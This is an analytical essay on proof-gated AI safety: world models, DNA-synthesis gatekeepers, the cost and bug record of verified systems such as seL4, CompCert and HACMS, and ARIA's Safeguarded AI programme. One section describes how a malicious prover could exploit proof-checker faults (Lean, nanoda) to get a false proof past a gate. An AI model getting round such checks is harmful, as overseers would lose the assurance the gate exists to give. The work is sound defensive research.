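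Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the claim that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. This argument has some merit, but a defender's model has to cover every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker needs a model good enough for only one. The defender's model also has to be in a form that people can audit, whereas the attacker's knowledge can stay hidden in a network's weights.

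A programmer who strongly supports proof-carrying code explained under Dickson's post that you need to know only the program to prove that it resists attack, but you need to know everything else to prove that it is no threat to anything else. A series of harmless-looking requests might set off an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet, and no proof can rule this out unless its model includes that server. The programmer thought proving a piece of DNA harmless would be the same kind of problem, but much harder.

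### The dispute over DNA synthesis

People on both sides of the DNA dispute have often been talking about different machines. One predicts whether a sequence is harmful, and another enforces an approved list. Ammann has proposed a third that tests whether a virus could enter human cells.

The most ambitious version would predict harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a system that would reject sequences that could help to make pathogens or poisons, accept beneficial ones, and keep the risk below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require quantum chemistry far beyond what anyone can do. Dickson compares it with a 2022 simulation, among the most advanced of its time, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last for weeks. A sequence could also do harm without being part of a virus, for example if someone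 inserted it directly into a person's cells. The critics seem to be right about this version, at least for now.

With the approved list, the machine needs almost no biology built into it. Proving that the gatekeeper applies the list correctly is ordinary software verification, although the hardware also has to resist tampering. The biosafety board takes responsibility for the biology, and it can use experiments and judgement without having to express its reasons in logic.

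The drawback is that the machine refuses nearly every possible sequence. There are about a trillion possible DNA sequences of only 20 letters, and useful genes are much longer. A laboratory that designs 500 variants of an enzyme would have to wait for the board to review 500 new sequences. The board could speed this up by approving short pieces, but then it would have to consider what people could make by joining them.

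Dalrymple and colleagues also mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This specification is a list of forbidden sequences, which would be far more convenient for researchers than an approved list because it would not block harmless sequences that the board has not seen. But it would let through dangerous sequences that nobody has thought to include, so a proof that the machine obeys the list would not rule out new threats.

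Ammann's test is meant to avoid both extremes. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann argues, it is enough to model each pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check that none could let the virus in. This avoids simulating a whole body, since each model would cover only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If any pair might allow entry, the machine would refuse, even though this would also block some useful gene therapies. Ammann would then relax the rule by developing antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein in advance, but admits that much of this is beyond current abilities.

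This is an attempt at a sound overapproximation, and it answers Dickson's point about simulating whole bodies. But it covers only one route to harm. A toxin may damage cells from the outside, and a sequence that cannot enter a cell by itself may get in with help. A machine using only this test could correctly certify that a virus cannot enter human cells and still make something dangerous.

The test could also be too cautious to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virus has 10 proteins and the model covers 3,000 human surface proteins, which makes 30,000 pairs. If the model raises a false alarm for one harmless pair in 10,000, independently, a harmless virus has a 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing, or about 5 percent. The more interactions a model has to rule out, the lower its false alarm rate must be for harmless viruses to pass. Making the model less sensitive would reduce false alarms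 but increase the risk of missing a real route into the cell.

So the approved list is practical without any advance in biology, and the other two are research projects.

### The expert-system checklist

The causes that held back expert systems can be applied to a world model written by AI.

| Cause | What an AI author takes over | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Little, since faster writing does not give an open-ended subject a boundary | Choose a setting with clear limits |
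| Acquisition | Most of the reading and writing | Settle disagreements and measure what nobody has measured |
| Brittleness | Searching for cases the model handles badly | Decide what the system should do in them |
| Upkeep | Most of the rewriting and all of the re-proving | Notice that the world has changed and audit the new version |
| Uncertainty | The calculations | Justify the limits and the value of ε |
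| Frame problem | Listing what each action can change | Look for things missing from the model altogether |
| Qualification problem | Listing the conditions on which an action depends | Make sure the conditions hold on site |
| Adoption | Much of the cost of building the model | Put up with the refusals |

AI helps most with knowledge acquisition, which the MYCIN team considered the critical bottleneck. An AI can read every paper on a subject and does not run out of time for interviews, but it cannot report a measurement that nobody has made.

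Sound overapproximation also changes the frame problem. In a program such as R1, a fact stayed true unless some rule changed it, so a missing rule could lead to a false conclusion. A cautious world model can instead assume that anything may change unless the model rules it out. If the model omits the fact that moving a cup leaves the door closed, the robot cannot prove that the door is still closed and has to check, which makes it slower but no less safe.

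This works only for variables the model includes. The tank's engineers could not have allowed for every possible amount of stored heat, because they had forgotten that the heating element stored any. AI could help by comparing a new model with thousands of similar ones and pointing out that models of other heaters include this variable. A new kind of machine may have no similar models to compare with.

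Experts would still have to audit a model written by an AI. If the model had 100,000 rules and 50 of them contained a serious mistake, the error rate would be one in 2,000, which would be impressive for human authors. An expert who read 1,000 rules chosen at random would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of the 50. But the proposer searches among all the actions that the model permits, and one bad rule may be enough to get a dangerous action through the gate. Experts would have to read nearly all the rules or trust other AI systems to do so.

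Experts who check a machine-written world model would need to know both the subject and the modelling language. Few biologists can read formal logic, and those who can will be in demand. A project to build a large world model could have too few qualified reviewers, much as MYCIN's builders had too few specialists who could explain what they knew.

### Coverage or transparency

Some concepts are hard to put into rules. The cart's specification covers "anyone", so its gate needs a way to recognise a person. The engineers could define a person as any warm object taller than half a metre. Every auditor would understand that rule, and somebody would soon notice that it misses a crawling baby. A neural network trained on millions of images would recognise the baby, along with people in wheelchairs or under blankets. But nobody could find out whom the network misses by reading it, and the proof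 would establish only that the moving cart never touches anything the network classifies as a person.

This is a level 4 specification, with readable logic around an unreadable concept. The unreadable concept lets the specification cover more of what people mean but leaves them less to check. World models have the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. The system in *Code World Model* similarly uses a readable program to keep track of a scene and a learned video model to turn it into realistic images, so a guarantee about the program would not extend to the images.

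Tegmark and Omohundro hope to turn what neural networks learn into ordinary code. They think networks are needed for learning, but that once a network has found a good method, conventional software can carry it out just as well. Either the network would write the code, or another AI would extract the method by studying the network's inner workings. They admit that an AI may need to be at the level of artificial general intelligence before it can explain all its own knowledge this way, which some researchers would consider too late. Even if the approach works, the code for recognising a person might run to millions of lines. Each line would be readable, as in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no one has read that proof. A mathematician can still rely on the short statement at the end of it, whereas the auditors would have no short statement of what a person looks like.

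Engineers can sometimes write a specification without defining a person. If the cart has to stop for every object in its path, the specification fits on one line. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend looking for requirements like this, which apply to the whole system and do not depend on whether each part identifies things correctly. The cart will also stop for paper bags, which is probably acceptable in a hospital, but an ambulance that braked hard for every paper bag would be dangerous in traffic.

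## What has formal verification cost and delivered, and can it keep pace with learned systems?

Defenders of provable safety can point to projects from the past twenty years in which small teams built an operating-system kernel, a compiler and a drone's flight software along with machine-checked proofs. Other people have tried hard to break these systems and mostly failed. A forecaster who starts from these projects instead of Cyc will be much more hopeful, so it matters what the teams proved and how much work it took.

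### A kernel and a compiler

One mistake in an operating system's kernel can undo the security of every program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the jobs that need full control of the machine and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. In 2009 the Trustworthy Systems group in Australia finished proving that seL4's C code does nothing its specification rules out. So no program running on seL4 can crash the kernel or make it corrupt its own memory, provided the compiler, the hardware and the code outside the proof work correctly.

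By Trustworthy Systems' count, the proof of the seL4 kernel covered 7,500 lines of C. It left out another 1,200 lines that start the kernel up and 600 lines of assembly. The proof itself was 200,000 lines long. Writing the kernel took about two person-years and proving it correct took 11. The whole project, including new tools and research, took about 25 person-years.

The verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 that early users had found before the team began to verify it in earnest. Many were typos, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

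Changing a verified program can take a lot of work. When the seL4 team added a small system call, updating the proof took less than a week. Adding a new kind of permission changed less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke properties that other parts of the proof relied on. R1's rules also interacted in unforeseen ways, but its programmers had to find the problems themselves, whereas seL4's proof checker rejected every step that no longer worked.

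CompCert, which Xavier Leroy built at the French institute INRIA, translates C programs into instructions for a processor. Its proof establishes that the translated program behaves as the original did, as long as the original avoids operations that the C standard leaves undefined. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, collected figures for CompCert, seL4 and six other verified systems, including these:

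| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for a similar unverified kernel |
| CompCert compiler | 42,000 in all | 3 | Compiled programs run 12% slower than with a common setting of the compiler gcc |
| FSCQ file system | 24,000 in all | Under 5 | 80% of the speed of a simple unverified one |
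| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Up to twice as slow on most tests |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 in all | 0.5 | 24% overhead on ten websites |

seL4's proof had more than doubled in length by then. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the group had gone on to cover the binary code, security properties and more kinds of processor.

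At seL4's rate, a person-year of proof covers about 900 lines of code, so a system of ten million lines would take about 11,000 person-years. A 2006 estimate found fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts in the world. Together they would have needed at least two years for that one system, and probably longer, because the parts of a large program depend on each other in more ways. AI that writes proofs changes these estimates a great deal, but they were roughly right when most of today's researchers formed their opinions.

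CompCert took much less effort than seL4. Fisher and her colleagues suggest this is partly because correctness is easier to define for a compiler. The compiled program must behave like the source program, whereas nobody can describe a kernel's correct behaviour so briefly. A compiler also works in stages, which Leroy could verify separately, while the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

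### Attacks on a drone and a helicopter

HACMS, a DARPA programme, tested whether formal methods could keep hackers out of vehicles. A team of professional attackers first had six weeks with each vehicle and its source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They commanded a quadcopter in flight to stop accepting its operator's signals, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

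The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, largely in new languages that rule out memory errors. They proved that it ignores every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that any valid message reaching it eventually gets to the motor controller. The attackers had another six weeks and could not break in.

The second phase came closer to a proof-gated design. The researchers added an unverified vision program on Linux and used seL4 to separate it from the flight software. This time they gave the attackers full control of the Linux side. The attackers wrecked the vision program during a flight, but they could not break out of the Linux side or disturb the flying. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots, got a similar setup, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

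In the last phase, both aircraft got a verified geofence, a program that overrides any command that would take them outside a set area. It kept the helicopter inside even when the camera came with malicious software preinstalled.

This is good evidence that a small verified program can contain a large untrusted one, which could just as well have been a neural network. But the tests lasted only six weeks, the attackers could not touch the vehicles, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked. A geofence also does not protect people inside it. To protect them, the engineers would have needed a model of where people might be, which is far harder to write than the coordinates of a field.

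### Where the bugs turn up

Several groups have looked for bugs in verified programs and found them. John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah built Csmith, which tests compilers by generating random C programs and comparing the results from different compilers. By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs in various compilers. Those in the verified compiler CompCert were either in a part that had not been proved correct or in the model of the hardware. For example, the model omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce an invalid instruction. After Leroy fixed and extended CompCert, tests using about six years of processor time found no more wrong translations.

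Ordinary compilers improved too. A few years later, Regehr ran a million random programs through a newer CompCert and the two leading open-source compilers, GCC and Clang, and found no detectable mistakes in any of the three. Years of testing and repair can evidently make a program much more reliable. But GCC and Clang had been through hundreds of repairs prompted by the same tool, so passing its tests is weaker evidence about programs the tool never generates, which CompCert's proof also covers.

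*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything that could still make CompCert produce wrong code. None of the problems it lists were in the verified parts. Most were in the last step, which expands and prints the processor's instructions. A mistake there in copying blocks of memory made CompCert silently produce wrong code on four kinds of processor.

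They also found errors that had done no harm yet. Some descriptions of instructions omitted the fact that the instruction overwrites a certain register. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in that register. If somebody had added an optimisation that kept important data there, every proof would still have passed, but the compiled programs would have been wrong. An AI's world model could contain the same kind of error for years, until the proposer found a plan that depended on it.

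A larger study looked at three verified distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk
- 3 in the verification tools
- 2 in the specifications
- none in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking

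One server depended on each request arriving in one piece and crashed when a request arrived in two. Another depended on a reliable network, so a duplicated packet could overwrite a newer value with an old one. Two of the faults in the tools could make the verifier approve incorrect programs.

The faulty parts were only a few hundred lines in each system, a tiny share of what people had to trust. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a testing tool for just those parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result fits what happened to CompCert. It also suggests that it is sensible to prove the complicated core correct and test the assumptions around it.

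Software written and proved by AI shows the same pattern. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file-compression library with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on the library by a Claude agent that wasn't told the code had a proof. In 105 million test runs over a weekend, the agent found two bugs. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no proof. A 156-byte file that listed several exabytes of contents made the program run out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the software underneath every Lean program. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code.

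Symbolic Software (2026) reports finding three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, Cryspen's cryptography library. Two were in the mathematical specification and one was in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation describes as complete. The two firms were in a public dispute, so the account is one-sided. If it is right, specification errors are not confined to old research prototypes, and users also have to check which proofs a developer has finished.

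### Proofs from somebody who wants to cheat

Nearly all of this record comes from people trying to write correct proofs. Coq, the proof checker behind CompCert, has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé are not very worried about this, because an honest developer would have to trigger such a bug by accident, and the error would have to go unnoticed in both inspection and testing.

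That reassurance does not apply to a proof-gated AI, which is meant to remove the need to trust the proof's author. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a fault in its kernel, the small program that makes the final check. A malicious program could have used the fault to get any statement accepted as proved, even a false one. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this fault but had recently had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean fault, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

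Developers fixed both bugs quickly, and a gate can use a much simpler logic than Lean's, which leaves less to attack. Still, CompCert's clean record is weak evidence of how well a checker would resist a capable system that searches it for flaws. HACMS is the better precedent because attackers deliberately tried to break it.

### The argument of 1979

Omohundro blames the 1979 article *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, for holding computing back.

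De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work. This process catches most of the errors. They did not expect anyone to do the same for proofs about programs, because such proofs are long and extremely dull. They also thought that the specification of a real program would be about as complicated as the program, and that programs change too often for anyone to keep re-proving them. They concluded that ease of verification "should not dominate program language design".

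Their objection about dullness is weaker now. seL4's proof is as tedious as they predicted, but a machine checks it. Omohundro agrees with them that proofs have a social role but draws the opposite conclusion. An engineer with a good argument for a design in their head may struggle to convince a colleague, and the manager can only go by the engineer's reputation. If the engineer has a formal proof, anybody can run the checker.

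Their other two points have held up better. Bugs in verified systems show that people still need to read specifications and argue about them, and a small change to seL4 could take a person-year of work. The process they described, in which people read and debate proofs, now applies to specifications instead, as it does in machine-checked mathematics.

It is unclear whether the article set computing back by decades. Around the time it appeared, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, was trying to verify a secure version of Unix. After five person-years, the team had finished 90 percent of the specification and 20 percent of the proofs. The simplifications that made proof possible had also made the kernel about ten times slower. The project was limited by its tools, and a kinder article would not have helped it. More enthusiasm for verification might have brought better tools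 sooner, but it is unlikely to have produced the faster computers and solvers that later projects relied on.

### Cost, demand and habit

Chip makers are a useful test of Omohundro's explanation, because they adopted formal verification while most software companies ignored it. In 1994 a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led to a replacement programme that cost the company $475 million. A chip maker cannot correct the circuits in a chip it has already sold, so it has a strong reason to pay for proofs. Chip engineers adopted verification even though they had heard the same arguments against it as everybody else.

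Customers usually bear the cost of software bugs. Fisher and her colleagues point out that society has not traditionally held developers responsible for flaws, and think verification might become a very good investment in some industries if it did. They doubt that full proofs will ever be worth the expense for web entertainment, where being first matters more. Cheaper methods with weaker guarantees are more widely used. Facebook's Infer, for example, looks for only a few kinds of error, but it checks a code change in under ten minutes, so programmers can use it every day.

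Formal methods experts tend to blame people more than prices. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, asked 130 of them what limits adoption in industry, and let them choose several answers:

| Limiting factor | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
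| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| The methods cost too much for no perceived immediate benefit | 26.9% |
| The methods are too slow for the market | 17.7% |

This is weaker support for Omohundro than it seems, because these experts had made their careers in formal methods, and people rarely think their own product costs too much. Training engineers and living with unreliable tools are also costs, even if the survey lists them separately. When Garavel and colleagues asked about profit, only 15 percent said formal methods pay off immediately, while 59 percent expected a return in the medium and long term. A manager who has to ship a product this year could reasonably decline to use formal methods without being prejudiced against mathematics.

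Cost and weak demand seem to explain most of the slow adoption of formal verification, and habit some of the rest. Jane Street changed its mind once AI had made proofs cheaper, which supports this explanation. This is fairly good news for provable safety, because the record of the past forty years partly reflects costs that are now falling. Demand is less encouraging, because an AI company whose customers bear the losses from its mistakes has the same weak incentive to verify its systems that software companies have always had.

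### What a gate costs in a race

Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicit software cannot match machine learning everywhere. If so, machine learning will do better on a "residual" of tasks, and somebody will have to deal with the risks of the systems that do them.

Omohundro replies that nobody needs to give up machine learning, because only the gate is explicit software. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's version of the objection, since checking a neural network's plans does not make it worse at planning. The commercially relevant comparison, however, is between a network with a gate and the same network without one.

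Suppose a network takes ten seconds to work out an action and one more second to find the proof, and the gate rejects 5 percent of good actions because the world model is conservative. The gated network then does about 86 percent (0.95 × 10/11) of the useful work it would do without the gate. If finding the proof takes as long as working out the action and the gate rejects 20 percent of good actions, the figure drops to 40 percent.

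The owner can make up for this by running two and a half times as many copies, if the tasks are independent. Extra copies help much less when each action has to wait for the one before it, and not at all when the gate will never allow the action.

Suppose that each useful action is worth £1, and that without the gate one action in a million causes an accident. With the first set of figures, the gate costs about 14 pence per action. Even if it prevents every accident, it pays for itself only when an accident costs more than about £140,000. If the owner pays only a tenth of the damage, that threshold rises to about £1.4 million. A rule that made owners pay for all of it would lower the threshold as much as a tenfold cut in the gate's running cost.

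The delay is much smaller when the proof is about a program instead of a single action. In one project, a computer took seven and a half hours to prove a division circuit correct, but that one proof covers every chip with the circuit. seL4 passes messages about 10 percent more slowly than its unverified rival, because the team stopped adding special fast paths once the speed was good enough. If an AI can write a controller and prove it safe in advance, the gate need not slow down each decision, but the gate has to check plans as they come when the situation keeps changing in ways nobody foresaw.

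### Gates on the machines or on the AI

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that anybody can turn a tool into an agent by adding a loop. Omohundro therefore puts the gates on the machines the agent would use. He admits the problem would be simpler if dangerous AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, because governments could regulate those, but he suspects that models small enough to run on a phone may be able to do harm. If so, no rule about AI companies would be enough, and the things an AI might attack would need their own protections.

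The HACMS quadcopter drops any message without valid credentials, whether a person, a program or a hostile AI sent it. The owner has a good reason to want this, because it protects their aircraft.

The gate on a DNA machine, by contrast, refuses some of its owner's orders and mostly protects other people. One manufacturer that sells machines without gates could undo the work of all the others. Verified engineering offers little help here, because nobody was forced to buy seL4, and its success depended on customers who wanted it for their own benefit. For DNA machines, the objection about competition is therefore about regulation, and better proofs will not resolve it.

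### Work without a specification

Omohundro goes too far when he also claims that an AI which accepts only formal problem statements, and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem people want solved as well as an unrestricted AI could. If a hospital asked an AI to write to a frightened patient about a diagnosis, a gate could usefully check that the dose in the letter matches the prescription. But nobody can write a formal statement of what makes the letter clear and kind, so the hospital would have to leave that part to the AI's training and a nurse's judgement.

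Much of what people pay AI to do is like the rest of that letter. They want advice, designs, translations or a program that "feels faster". These tasks are the largest remaining part of Hatfield-Dodds's residual, and more computing power will not shrink that part, because there is no statement of what to prove.

Ammann, who had already ruled out chatbots, starts the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme with software security, where the need is urgent. The plan moves next to chips and the software that runs directly on them, then to systems that control or plan physical processes, such as power grids, water treatment, railway signals and medical devices. In some of these systems, the AI would only recommend a plan, with a guarantee relative to the model, and people would decide whether to follow it.

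The list also includes climate, epidemics and whole economies. Ammann's aim for these is more modest, because researchers disagree about what causes what. The tools might only check that a model's parts are consistent with each other and with the evidence, rather than prove the model correct. That could help scientists a good deal, but it would not justify letting an AI act on the model without supervision.

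The suitable domains are valuable, and an AI could do serious damage in several of them. But they are far from covering everything a generally capable AI would be asked to do. Advocates need to account for the remaining tasks if they present gates as the way to make powerful AI safe in general, but not if they present them only as protection for particular machines and networks.

### ARIA's programme

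ARIA has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The original plan had three parts: building languages and software for writing world models and checking proofs, training machine learning systems for that work, and applying the results in industries where safety matters. ARIA hoped that working examples would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through gatekeepers.

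ARIA has since moved £18 million, about 30 percent of the total, from fine-tuning machine learning models to tools, and cancelled the machine learning part, Ammann reports in the revised plan of May 2026. The stated reason is that the most advanced AI improved faster than ARIA had expected. Ammann does not explain further, but a specially trained model would probably have fallen behind the next general one before anybody could make much use of it.

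Sutton could fairly count this as another case of the bitter lesson, but it was evidence against the programme's specialised AI, and ARIA responded by spending more on the formal work. The programme now assumes that other companies will supply the proposers, and it is building what general models don't provide: a common language for many kinds of model, a store where thousands of agents can work on the same proofs, and ways for people to inspect the results.

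Ammann calls the foundation of that language a "meta-ontology", which may worry readers who remember Cyc, though the two projects are only partly alike. Cyc's staff tried to write down the facts themselves, while ARIA's researchers want a grammar in which others can describe a pump or a power grid, much as the database language SQL lets people store any kind of record. Ammann cites SQL as a precedent, and it is an encouraging one, but its designers did not have to cover continuous motion, chance and neural networks in one system. A language designed to suit every use may also be too awkward for any particular one.

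The second reason was that international agreement on gatekeepers had come to look less likely. The programme's newer aim is to make society more resilient, and a verified network router helps with that even if no AI company adopts a gatekeeper.

The May plan does not report a finished demonstration. It cites seL4 and HACMS, which are years older than the programme, as evidence that the goal is possible. By May, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the demonstration as an aim, and the agency was still taking proposals in cybersecurity. Several of the theory projects had ended by then.

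So far, the programme has produced little for people who asked to see a working example, although research on foundations often takes longer than two years. It runs until the end of 2027. Some success by then is quite likely because the programme is starting with cybersecurity, where verified software already has a good record. For the same reason, that success would count for much less than a grid controller that stayed within its proven limits through a bad winter. Ammann has not yet decided whether to invite another round of applications in 2027.
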